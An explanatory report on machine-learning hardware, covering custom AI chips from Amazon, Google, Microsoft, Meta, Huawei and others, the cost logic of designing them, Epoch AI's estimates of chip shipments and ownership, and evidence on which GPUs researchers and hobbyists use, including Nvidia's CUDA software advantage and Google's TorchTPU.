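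Inference chips can also fail or become outdated. Tesla reportedly ended AI4.5 because of memory bandwidth problems, and Hardware 3 is too weak to run the driving software that Tesla once promised to owners of cars fitted with it. A firm can move its training to new GPUs, but upgrading the chips in its cars means replacing the computer in each one.

AI5 may let Tesla make training chips more cheaply, because it would spread the cost of one design across robots and training clusters. But its estimated memory bandwidth is less than half that of the H100, so it would suit only training work that does many operations on each byte it loads.

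## Other firms with their own chips, and why they build them

Most of Nvidia's largest customers design machine-learning chips too, as do several Chinese firms and start-ups. The table lists the main designers apart from Google, Apple and Tesla. AMD, Cerebras, Huawei and Cambricon make chips mainly to sell, while the others mostly build for their own data centres.

| Firm | Chips | Main use | Recent generation | Can outsiders buy or rent them? |
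|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | training and inference | Trainium3 (2025), Trainium3SR (2026) | rent, through Amazon's cloud |
| Microsoft | Maia | inference | Maia 200 (2026) | only indirectly, through Microsoft's AI services |
| Meta | MTIA | ranking posts and adverts, more recently generative models | MTIA 300 to 500 (announced 2026) | no |
| OpenAI, with Broadcom | no public product name | inference | first generation, planned for late 2026 | no |
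| Huawei | Ascend | training and inference | Ascend 950 series (2026) | buy or rent, mainly in China |
| Cambricon | Siyuan | training and inference | Siyuan 590 | buy, mainly in China |
| Alibaba | Zhenwu | training and inference | Zhenwu 810E (2026) | rent, through Alibaba's cloud |
| Baidu | Kunlun | training and inference | Kunlun M100 (2026), for inference | buy or rent, mainly in China |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | training and inference | MI450 (2026) | buy or rent |
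| Cerebras | Wafer-Scale Engine | training and very fast inference | WSE-3 (2024) | buy or rent |

### Amazon

Amazon has the largest custom-chip programme after Google's. Annapurna Labs, a chip firm that Amazon bought, designs the chips. In February 2026 Amazon said that more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", each with about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed. Anthropic is the main user. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon campuses built largely for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about a million of the chips running at the end of 2025.

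In December 2026 Amazon introduced the Trainium3SR, which only generates text. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, an ordinary Trainium3 first processes the prompt, which is limited by arithmetic speed. The Trainium3SR then generates the answer token by token. This step is limited by memory bandwidth, so the chip keeps the model's weights in on-chip memory. A whole system has a memory bandwidth of 41,000 TB/s, more than 12,000 times that of an H100. Hardwareluxx gives 512 GB of on-chip memory, which must also be the total for a system, since even the Cerebras WSE-3, a chip as big as a dinner plate, has only 44 GB.

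Amazon says that its language model, Ergo, generates more than 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with both chips. For now it offers the faster mode only as a limited preview. Tesla's D1 also relied on on-chip memory, but Tesla used the chip for training, while Amazon uses on-chip memory only for the step that most needs the bandwidth. The next general chip, Trainium4, should arrive in the second half of 2027 with ten times the 4-bit speed of Trainium3 and five times the memory bandwidth.

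So far, customers have rented these chips. The title of a SemiAnalysis report by Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, suggests that Amazon may have begun to sell them too, as Google did with TPUs in July.

Amazon also keeps buying GPUs. Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, said in December that it would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). He also claimed that Amazon has the world's largest fleet of them. That is doubtful, at least for the end of 2025, because Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year to Microsoft and about 9% to Amazon.

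### The other designers

Microsoft and Meta use their chips for their own services. Microsoft runs large language models on Maia. Meta first used its chips for the programs that choose which posts and adverts to show, a huge and steady load like the one that justified Google's first TPU. Both firms still rely mainly on Nvidia, and Epoch AI leaves their chips out of its estimates because they make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

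OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI. All the computing that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 drew about 1.9 gigawatts. The plan is part of a wider shift towards chips from firms other than Nvidia. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) reports a tally by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan of the deals that large AI laboratories have announced for 2026 and later. Nvidia accounts for 12.1 of the nearly 44 gigawatts, or 28%. OpenAI's Broadcom chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs together account for 23 gigawatts, more than half. Much of this promised capacity may arrive late or never.

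Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, but estimates of its output vary widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department 200,000. Epoch AI suggests that the department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Cambricon sells to other Chinese firms, while Alibaba and Baidu first made chips for their own cloud services.

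Cerebras, an American company, makes one chip from an entire silicon wafer. Other designers cut a wafer into dozens of chips and then have to reconnect them. Keeping the circuits together gives the Cerebras chip very high bandwidth, but its on-chip memory is too small to hold a large model, so such a model must run across several wafers.

### The cost of a GPU and the cost of a custom chip

A firm that buys an Nvidia GPU pays the cost of making the chip plus Nvidia's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs. At a 75% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $4,000. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

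Google's Ironwood has nearly the same peak speed as Nvidia's B200. Epoch AI estimates that Ironwood costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for it. Broadcom, Google's design partner, keeps about 60% of that price. The two chips cost similar amounts to produce, so Google's saving comes almost entirely from paying Broadcom a smaller margin than Nvidia charges. Amazon does more of the design work itself, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Trainium2 costs it about $4,000 per chip.

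In exchange for the saving, the firm must pay for the design before it has a single working chip. Engineers have to design and test the circuits, pay for the first production run and write the software. This cost is much the same for a thousand chips as for a million. The number of chips needed to recover it is:

```
break-even number = design cost ÷ (work ratio × GPU price − cost of own chip)
```

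The work ratio is the amount of useful work one custom chip does divided by the amount one GPU does. Suppose, for illustration, that a design costs $1 billion, each finished chip costs $10,000 and a GPU costs $30,000. At a work ratio of 1, each custom chip saves $20,000, so the design pays for itself after 50,000 chips. That number rises quickly if the chip is slower or the GPU is cheaper.

| Work per custom chip, compared with a GPU | Break-even if a GPU costs $30,000 | Break-even if Nvidia cuts the price to $20,000 |
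|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| 75% | 80,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
| 50% | 200,000 chips | never |

In the last case, two custom chips together cost $20,000 and replace one $20,000 GPU, so the firm can't recover the design cost however many chips it makes. The formula also leaves out servers, networking and electricity. Including them would make slow chips an even worse deal, since a firm needs twice as many servers for chips that do half the work.

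The firm also has limited time to reach the break-even number. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appeared 3.9 years after the chip's release. Older chips can still run inference, but a firm that wants to train the largest models has to pay for a new design every few years.

### Which firms pass the test

Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025. At $12,000 each, that would buy about a million chips, 20 times the break-even number in the example. The true count is probably higher, because older TPUs are cheaper.

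Amazon probably passes this test too. A $4,000 Trainium2 has two-thirds of the peak speed of an H100. At an average price of $25,000, two-thirds of an H100 would cost about $16,500, so each Trainium2 saves about $12,500. For 1.4 million chips, that is $17.5 billion before the costs of design and software. The comparison with the H100 favours Amazon, because the newer B200 gives more speed per dollar. Against B200s at $35,000 each, the saving would be about $6,000 per Trainium2, or $8.5 billion in total. Both figures assume that Trainium2 reaches the same share of its peak speed as a GPU, which is uncertain, and they depend on one firm's estimate of the chip's cost.

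Microsoft and Meta clearly need a lot of computing power. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, and Meta bought 224,000. It is unclear how much of these GPUs' work the companies' own chips can take over. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. If all of it had paid for chips at an illustrative price of $5,000 each, Meta would have received nearly 200,000. Those chips could replace much of the GPUs' work only if each did a large share of what a GPU does.

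OpenAI would pass if it carried out its 10-gigawatt plan. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips, so 10 gigawatts would supply about 5 million chips. The greater risk would then be that the design performs badly or arrives late.

For Chinese firms, the price of an Nvidia GPU matters less, because US export controls restrict the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China. A chip that would not be worth making in the US may be worth making in China if the alternative is a much weaker GPU or none at all. Huawei and Cambricon, like Cerebras, recover their design costs from customers, so they need enough buyers rather than enough work of their own.

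A laboratory with 1,000 GPUs would recover only $20 million, or 2% of the design cost in the example, even if it saved $20,000 on each chip.

Firms also design chips for reasons other than cost. According to Epoch AI, leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy. A firm with its own design has a second source of supply and more leverage in negotiations with Nvidia. It can also build a chip for a workload that no GPU handles well, as Amazon did with the Trainium3SR.

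### Epoch AI's estimates

Most makers do not publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates the numbers from company accounts, analysts' reports and occasional statements by executives, with a different method for each maker:

- For Nvidia, it divides the revenue from computing hardware by the average price of each type of GPU.
- For Google, it starts with Broadcom, which earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 financial year. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators, and Google accounted for roughly 90% of the $13 billion. Dividing the result by an estimated price for each generation of TPU gives the number of chips.
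- For Amazon, it relies mainly on the company's figure of 1.4 million.
- For Huawei, it combines other analysts' estimates, and for Cambricon it works from the company's annual report.

Epoch AI then converts each total into H100-equivalents. The latest figures, for April to June 2026, appear in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*.

| Designer | Share of AI computing power shipped, April–June 2026 |
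|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62.5% |
| Google | 25.4% |
| Amazon | 4.6% |
| AMD | 4.1% |
| Huawei | 3.2% |

Nvidia's share has not dropped below 58% in any quarter since early 2025. It shipped about 2.5 times as much computing power as Google, but its data-centre revenue was more than five times that of Broadcom's AI business, at $89 billion in the three months to July compared with $16.7 billion in the three months to August. Much of the difference is the margin that Google avoids paying by using its own chips.

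Google was also the largest owner of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of these, with a likely range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest American operators of data centres, owned 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024.

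Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI has since estimated the smuggled chips at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Adding the middle estimate would raise China's share to about 8%.

AI chips are often used by companies other than their owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, although both own very little hardware. It estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was using about 1.6 million, less than a third of what its parent company owned.

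### How far to trust the numbers

The top of most of Epoch AI's ranges is about twice the bottom. The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable, because Nvidia has published enough to check them. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The Amazon estimates are the weakest. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, but a month later Amazon's own figure was 1.4 million.

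For Google, the result depends heavily on the price of a TPU. Estimates for Ironwood range from $8,000 to $13,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50% more chips than at Epoch AI's figure of $12,000.

H100-equivalents are also a flawed unit because they count only peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI has therefore built a second index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve when AI agents work with long texts. It accounts for memory, the links between chips and low-precision arithmetic as well as speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity of all chips sold grew 4.6-fold by this index in the year to mid-2026, while peak speed grew 2.6-fold.

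The choice of index also changes the ranking. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips had 50% of the world's peak speed but 73% of its capacity for this kind of inference. Nvidia's lead in serving AI agents may therefore be larger than its share of peak speed suggests. But the index is calculated from specifications. When Epoch AI checked it with Kimi K3, a large open model, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed.

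The estimates also omit the chips of Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba and Baidu, which makes Nvidia's share look slightly too high.

### The suppliers they share

A firm that designs its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's margin but still depends on Nvidia's suppliers. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to TSMC, which has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

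Most of these chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. This memory costs roughly $10–20 per gigabyte, so Ironwood's 192 GB would cost $1,900 to $3,800, probably more than half of what the chip costs to make. TSMC then joins the memory and the processor in a process called CoWoS. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, but customers still wanted more chips than they could get.

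Nvidia and the custom designers compete for the same factory time and memory. An analyst cited by Epoch AI says a shortage of TPUs has forced Google to buy large quantities of Nvidia GPUs. If memory is the bottleneck, ordering another company's chip does not help much, because that chip needs the same memory. However, the Trainium3SR and the Cerebras chip avoid this shortage by keeping data on the chip.

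These firms also depend on design partners. Broadcom works with Google, Meta and OpenAI, while Marvell and Alchip support Amazon. The Taiwanese firm MediaTek now also works with Google. Broadcom has also guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal under which Anthropic leases TPUs, according to Bloomberg figures reported by Hindustan Times.

Huawei is the main exception. It has relied on a separate manufacturing chain since US controls cut off its access to TSMC, and its chips made up about 6% of those sold in 2025. Chinese firms still find high-bandwidth memory hard to produce. A handful of companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands can limit how many chips every other large designer gets, so governments that want to control AI hardware can start with those companies.

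## What practitioners use, by survey and count

Chip sales are a poor guide to what most practitioners use, because one large data centre can buy more chips than thousands of people who each have a single video card. "Practitioner" here means anyone who trains, adapts or runs machine-learning models as work, study or hobby. A common claim is that most practitioners rely on consumer Nvidia GPUs. There is good evidence that they use Nvidia GPUs, at least among researchers, but much less evidence that those GPUs are consumer models.

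Nvidia sells its GPUs in three broad classes. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a study of computing at universities, lists the price and specifications of a popular card from each class.

| Class | Example | Price in 2024 | Memory | 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop (consumer) | RTX 3090 | $1,300 (second-hand) | 24 GB | 70 |
| Workstation | A6000 | $4,800 | 48 GB | 150 |
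| Data centre | A100 | $19,000 | 80 GB | 310 |

Workstation cards are hard to classify as either consumer or data-centre GPUs. The A6000 fits in a desktop computer, as a GeForce card does, but Nvidia makes it for professionals, and it costs nearly four times as much as a used RTX 3090. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, lists it among data-centre GPUs. Counting it as a consumer card would make the claim look stronger for academics, many of whom use it.

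### Frontier laboratories

The companies that train the largest models use data-centre chips rather than consumer GPUs, and not all of those chips are Nvidia's. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and other laboratories order chips from several designers. According to State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and nearly 19 gigawatts of other chips. Anthropic's deals cover about 1.3 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware and up to 12 gigawatts of other chips, mostly TPUs and Trainium. Most of these figures are upper limits on future deliveries, and OpenAI's Nvidia figure comes from a letter of intent, so they are weak evidence of what either company runs today.

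### Publishers of open models

Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the hardware used for training in the roughly 4,000 models most downloaded in early May 2026 from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, they describe this as the first systematic audit of its kind.

For each model, a program searched up to three sources: its Hugging Face page, its code on GitHub and any research paper linked to it. The program looked for terms associated with particular chipmakers, such as "CUDA" for Nvidia, "Trainium" for Amazon and "MLX" for Apple. A strong signal like "CUDA" could be enough to classify a model. If the signals were weaker, a language model made the decision.

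The researchers found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models (41%) and no usable sign of any chip for more than 40% of the models. Nvidia therefore appears in at least 68% of the models with a usable sign. Its share of the whole sample could range from 41%, if none of the models with unknown chips used Nvidia, to over 80%, if all of them did.

Models whose training hardware is undisclosed may well differ from the rest. Ríos and colleagues note that news reports have widely described DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, as training on Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek does not mention this in its model pages or technical reports. They found Ascend chips in the training documents of only one well-known laboratory, Zhipu AI. Closed models are no easier to check, since Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38% of them.

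Even a correct Nvidia signal usually does not show the class of GPU, because CUDA runs on both consumer GeForce cards and data-centre GPUs such as the H100. A few signals are more specific, such as the names of Amazon's rented servers with data-centre GPUs, but Ríos and colleagues do not divide the 1,581 models by GPU class. The audit therefore supports the Nvidia part of the claim but cannot test the part about consumer GPUs.

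Some of the Nvidia signals may also be wrong. Many model pages include sample code for running the model, and that code can mention CUDA even if the developer trained on other chips. Apple's count could have the same problem, because people often convert finished models to MLX to run them on a Mac.

The audit counts models rather than people, so a laboratory with 50 popular models counts 50 times, while a student whose model has few downloads is left out. The sample therefore probably underrepresents people who work on a single video card.

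### Chips named in research papers

Researchers often name their hardware in their papers, so academics are the easiest group to study. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) gives the number of papers that cite each chip. The publisher belongs to an investment firm, and Zeta Alpha, a search company, does the counting. The 2026 figures combine counts to 1 June with a projection for the rest of the year. Nvidia chips account for 44,715 of 49,339 citations, or about 91%. The table shows how the citations divide.

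| Nvidia chip | Class | Projected citations, 2026 | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | data centre | 15,327 | 34% |
| H100 and H200 | data centre | 9,823 | 22% |
| Blackwell generation | data centre | 902 | 2% |
| RTX 4090 | consumer | 6,557 | 15% |
| All others, including V100 and RTX 3090 | mixed | 12,106 | 27% |

Consumer cards account for less than 42% of the citations. The 42% figure counts every citation in the last row as a consumer card, but that row also includes the V100 and other old data-centre GPUs.

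This calculation depends on which chips Zeta Alpha counted. Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* listed only a few consumer Nvidia models, such as the 2080, 3090 and 4090, and left out workstation cards like the A6000. If the list is still similar, the count misses papers that used cheaper GeForce cards. Consumer cards would reach half only if it missed a great many of them.

Citations are also shifting away from consumer cards. Citations of the RTX 4090 were growing by 30% a year in mid-2025, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)*, but the projected growth for 2026 is 9%. Citations of the RTX 3090 fell by 23%, while those of the H100 and H200 more than doubled.

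*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at three leading language-processing conferences. The researchers used a language model to identify the hardware reported in each paper and tested it on 400 papers that people had read. About half of the papers named an identifiable GPU model, and only 167 reported using TPUs. The V100 was the most common GPU until 2022, and the A100 has been the most common since 2023.

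For each paper that named a GPU, they recorded the largest memory of any card in it. The median rose from about 16 GB in 2020 to nearly 48 GB in 2025. At least half of the 2025 papers that named a GPU therefore used one with more memory than the RTX 5090's 32 GB, the most on any GeForce card. The median paper in 2025 used GPUs with a combined speed of 1,248 trillion FLOP/s, equal to four A100s.

Papers are an incomplete record of the hardware their authors used. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 researchers about 312 of their papers on large general-purpose models. The researchers gave the type of GPU for 292 papers, but only 141 papers stated it in their text. Where both the paper and the author gave a number of GPUs, 46% of authors had used more than the paper stated and 15% had used fewer. Some explained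 that they had used several machines and reported only the one that ran most of their experiments. Counts of the GPUs named in papers may therefore miss consumer cards used for early tests.

Hao and colleagues' results otherwise match the other counts. Across 5,889 accepted papers, the A100 was the most common GPU, Nvidia made the ten most common types, and the median paper used four GPUs. In the survey, 24 of the 312 papers used other hardware, such as TPUs or ordinary processors.

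### Surveys of academics

Of these surveys, only the one by Khandelwal and colleagues had separate questions for academics about desktop, workstation and data-centre GPUs. In April 2024 they received answers from 50 researchers at 35 institutions in several countries, of whom about 60% were PhD students. They asked which models in each class respondents could use at their university, the largest memory available, and how long respondents could keep GPUs for a single project, in quantities from one to more than 64.

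The most popular models were the RTX 3090 (desktop), the A6000 (workstation) and the A100 (data centre). But 50% more respondents had access to data-centre GPUs than to desktop or workstation cards, and 10% had access to H100s. A typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Only 15% had any budget for cloud computing.

The survey's fifty respondents may not be typical, because the sample is small and the researchers recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups. The survey also asked about GPUs in university clusters, which leaves out cards in students' own computers, though one professor at an American liberal arts college reported having no cluster, just four RTX 3090s in a desktop. It is still one of the main sources on the subject, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) relies on it for its account of academic resources.

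According to Gil and Jha, research groups buy their own machines, which range from consumer cards like the 2080 and 4090 to A100s, while universities run shared clusters, typically with a few hundred A6000s, A100s or H100s. Researchers often try out a method on their group's machines and then scale it up on the campus cluster. A survey that allowed only one answer would misclassify these researchers, because they rely on both kinds of hardware. In Australia, too, the A100 is the main GPU in university clusters, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025), which found an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users.

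Two larger surveys are often cited in discussions of academic computing, but neither covered the type of GPU. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 language researchers, mainly students, academics and company researchers. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs or similar accelerators they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, and together they had 86% of the total. Someone with only a few GPUs could have either consumer or data-centre cards.

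In 2022, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University asked American AI researchers whether computing power was the main limit on their work (*Resource Democratization*, 2024). They invited researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals, as well as AI engineers in companies, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses.

Most respondents were more concerned about skilled people and data than about compute. For their most significant project, 90% rated specialised knowledge or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire staff and about a fifth would first buy compute. Academics and company researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most demanding project.

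Compute was still sometimes a problem. In the same survey, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked it, and those who already used the most compute worried most about getting more. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 57% had been unable to run an important experiment in the previous year. Both surveys predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which many more researchers began to work on large language models.

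The Georgetown results make it plausible that many researchers can manage with modest hardware, but they do not show that this hardware is a consumer card. GPU-hours also do not account for differences between chips. At peak speed, an RTX 3090 does less work in an hour than an A100 does in 15 minutes, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may use cheaper, slower GPUs than company researchers do.

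### Company data scientists

There is very little evidence about data scientists in ordinary companies. The Georgetown survey included 120 people from industry, but most worked for firms with more than 500 employees. Gelles and colleagues also note that they studied researchers rather than people who apply existing AI methods.

Among company respondents, 52% used their employer's own machines for at least some work, compared with 82% of academics. The others presumably rented computing power, and the large cloud companies mainly rent out data-centre GPUs. This suggests that consumer cards are less common in companies than in universities, although a firm's own machines could contain consumer or data-centre GPUs.

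Some company data scientists use no GPU of their own. Predicting next month's sales from a table of past figures, for example, often takes only an ordinary processor. Others may build products on GPT or Claude by sending requests to OpenAI or Anthropic, which choose the chips. In a large firm, these people may outnumber those who train neural networks, so any statement about most practitioners depends on whether it counts them.

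### People who run models at home

The claim is most likely to be true of hobbyists, since few people keep a server at home. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let hobbyists download a model and run it on their own computer. *Green AI* (2026) reports that Ollama has 177,000 stars on GitHub, which are roughly like bookmarks, and cites its strong adoption in the 2025 developer survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) tests models on a single consumer GPU because individuals and small organisations now run them that way.

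These sources show that running models at home is popular, but they don't show what hardware people use. Ollama also works on Macs and on computers without a separate GPU. Ríos and colleagues describe the growing community of people who run models locally as understudied, and there seems to be no published survey of their hardware.

The claim that most practitioners use Nvidia GPUs is less certain for hobbyists than for academics because of Apple's chips. Ríos and colleagues call MLX an accessible way to train and run models on a MacBook. Air Street Press projects that citations of Apple chips will rise from 741 in 2025 to 998 in 2026, more than twice as many as for AMD. It attributes this to developers running models locally. The number is tiny compared with Nvidia's, but it comes from research papers, and Macs may be much more common among people who do not publish.

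### The claim for each group

Whether most practitioners rely on consumer cards depends on the number of hobbyists and students, which nobody seems to have counted. If they far outnumber professionals, most practitioners could be using consumer cards, but those cards certainly don't provide most of the computing power. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre has 200,000 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation, according to Air Street Press. At 16-bit precision, their combined peak speed matches that of about 2.8 million RTX 3090s.

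| Group | Typical hardware | Mostly Nvidia? | Mostly consumer cards? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | many thousands of data-centre chips from several designers | depends on the laboratory | no | strong for the class of chip, moderate for the mix of designers |
| Publishers of popular open models | Nvidia GPUs, where they disclose anything | probably | unknown | moderate for Nvidia, none for the class of GPU |
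| Academics | about four GPUs at a time, often A100s, with A6000s and GeForce cards | yes | probably not, though many use them for some work | strong for Nvidia, moderate for the class of GPU |
| Company data scientists | employer's machines or rented GPUs; for some, no GPU | probably, if they use a GPU | probably not | weak |
| Hobbyists | a GeForce card or a Mac | probably, but many may use Macs | probably, apart from Mac users | weak |

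## Why GPUs remain the default

People who build models mostly use Nvidia GPUs because the cards are on general sale and because most machine-learning software was written for them. Low price was another reason until 2026, when a memory shortage pushed Nvidia's top consumer card to more than four times its list price.

### Access

Anyone can buy a GeForce card in a shop and put it in a personal computer, and a student who plays games may already own one. Custom chips are much harder to get, because their designers mostly rent them out, sell them inside larger systems and finished products, or keep them for themselves.

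People choose GPUs over custom chips because GPUs are easier to get, but that does not explain why they choose Nvidia's. Shops also sell AMD's Radeon cards, yet research papers cite AMD's chips far less often than Nvidia's. Software is the most likely reason.

### How CUDA connects a program to the chip

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source library that Meta released in 2016. UA.News' *Google open-sources TorchTPU to run PyTorch on its AI chips* cites estimates that 85% of AI applications use it. A PyTorch program describes a calculation in general terms, such as "multiply these two matrices". On an Nvidia GPU, the software then takes these steps:

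1. PyTorch copies the model and data into the GPU's memory, usually after a command that contains the word "cuda".
2. PyTorch looks up the version of the operation that suits the device.
3. That version often calls one of Nvidia's libraries. cuBLAS handles matrix multiplication, cuDNN handles convolutions and other neural-network operations, and NCCL moves data between GPUs.
4. The library picks a kernel, a short program that runs on the chip, to match the GPU model, the number format and the size of the matrices.
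5. Nvidia's driver starts the kernel, and the GPU divides the work among its threads.

PyTorch has about 300 basic operations, and another chip needs a fast version of each. A researcher who invents a new operation can write a kernel for it in CUDA, but that kernel runs only on Nvidia hardware. Business Standard's *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help*, a Reuters report from December 2025, describes how Nvidia's engineers spent years making PyTorch fast on the company's chips. Google's developers mostly used JAX, so Google tuned its TPU software for a library that most outside customers did not use.

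### What broke in 2023

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) measured how well three machine-learning libraries moved between chips. The study took about 65 functions from each library, the 20 most used plus a random sample from every level of popularity. It ran the library's own tests for each function on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU. The table shows the share of functions that failed some or all of their tests.

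| Library | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions were no more reliable, since 46% of PyTorch's 20 most used functions failed on the TPU. Some functions had no TPU version, some needed a number format the TPU lacked, and some failed the test because the TPU's 16-bit format rounded their results too coarsely.

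About 81% of the PyTorch functions that did run on the TPU took more than ten times as long as on the GPU. One that sorts numbers took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU. These slowdowns are weak evidence about long training runs, because the tests were tiny and much of the measured time went to preparing code and moving data. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that their tests differ from long training runs in this way.

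JAX ran on the same TPU with almost no failures, and 92% of its functions were faster there than on the GPU. PyTorch's problems therefore came mainly from its TPU software rather than the chip. The study tested a 2022 version of PyTorch, and Google has since replaced the software that connected PyTorch to TPUs.

### PyTorch on TPUs in 2026

The older software, PyTorch/XLA, was designed for training jobs in which every process runs identical code. In many PyTorch programs one process also keeps the logs, so developers had to find and remove such differences. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that allows them. TorchTPU translates PyTorch's operations into a smaller common set of about 110, which Google's XLA compiler turns into instructions for the TPU. Developers can also run operations one at a time while looking for errors, as they do on a GPU.

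In a talk about the project, van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), in *TorchTPU*, reported a test on 4,315 models downloaded from Hugging Face:

- 2,968 models (69%) ran on the TPU.
- 289 (7%) used operations that TorchTPU did not support. Only 14 operations were missing, so adding them could make most of these models work.
- 19 hit bugs in TorchTPU.
- The other 1,039 (24%) had problems with their scripts, the test system or the models themselves.

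This result is better than the 2023 one, but the two tests are not directly comparable because one counted functions and the other counted whole models. This test shows that a model runs, but not how fast it runs compared with a GPU.

Google released TorchTPU as open source in October 2026, a day after Amazon released a similar tool for Trainium. According to Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026), users of Hugging Face's main library can now send a model to a TPU by changing one argument, and Meta already runs language models and advertising systems this way. Google reports that training an 8-billion-weight model on as many as 8,192 Ironwood chips reached up to 52% of the TPUs' peak speed, but it gives no GPU figure for the same job.

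Some obstacles to moving from GPUs to TPUs remain. A change in input length can force the compiler to recompile the program, which Basile and colleagues list as an open problem. Many models also contain design choices that suit GPUs. For example, language models divide part of each layer into "attention heads", often 64 numbers wide, but current TPUs multiply most efficiently at widths of 128 or 256. A developer can fix this when designing a new model, but not easily in a finished one. CUDA kernels also need rewriting, because the lowest layer of the software is still specific to TPUs, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* (2026) explains.

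### AMD's software

AMD's counterpart to CUDA is ROCm. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall that their firm, SemiAnalysis, once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia in AI chips. By July 2026 they thought AMD had a great chance, provided it solved problems with manufacturing and software testing.

Speed can depend heavily on software. In early 2026, under 30 days of fixes to AMD's kernels and to vLLM, a popular program for running language models, made one large model respond up to 18 times as fast on the same chips. On another model, MiniMax M3, AMD caught up with Nvidia's B200.

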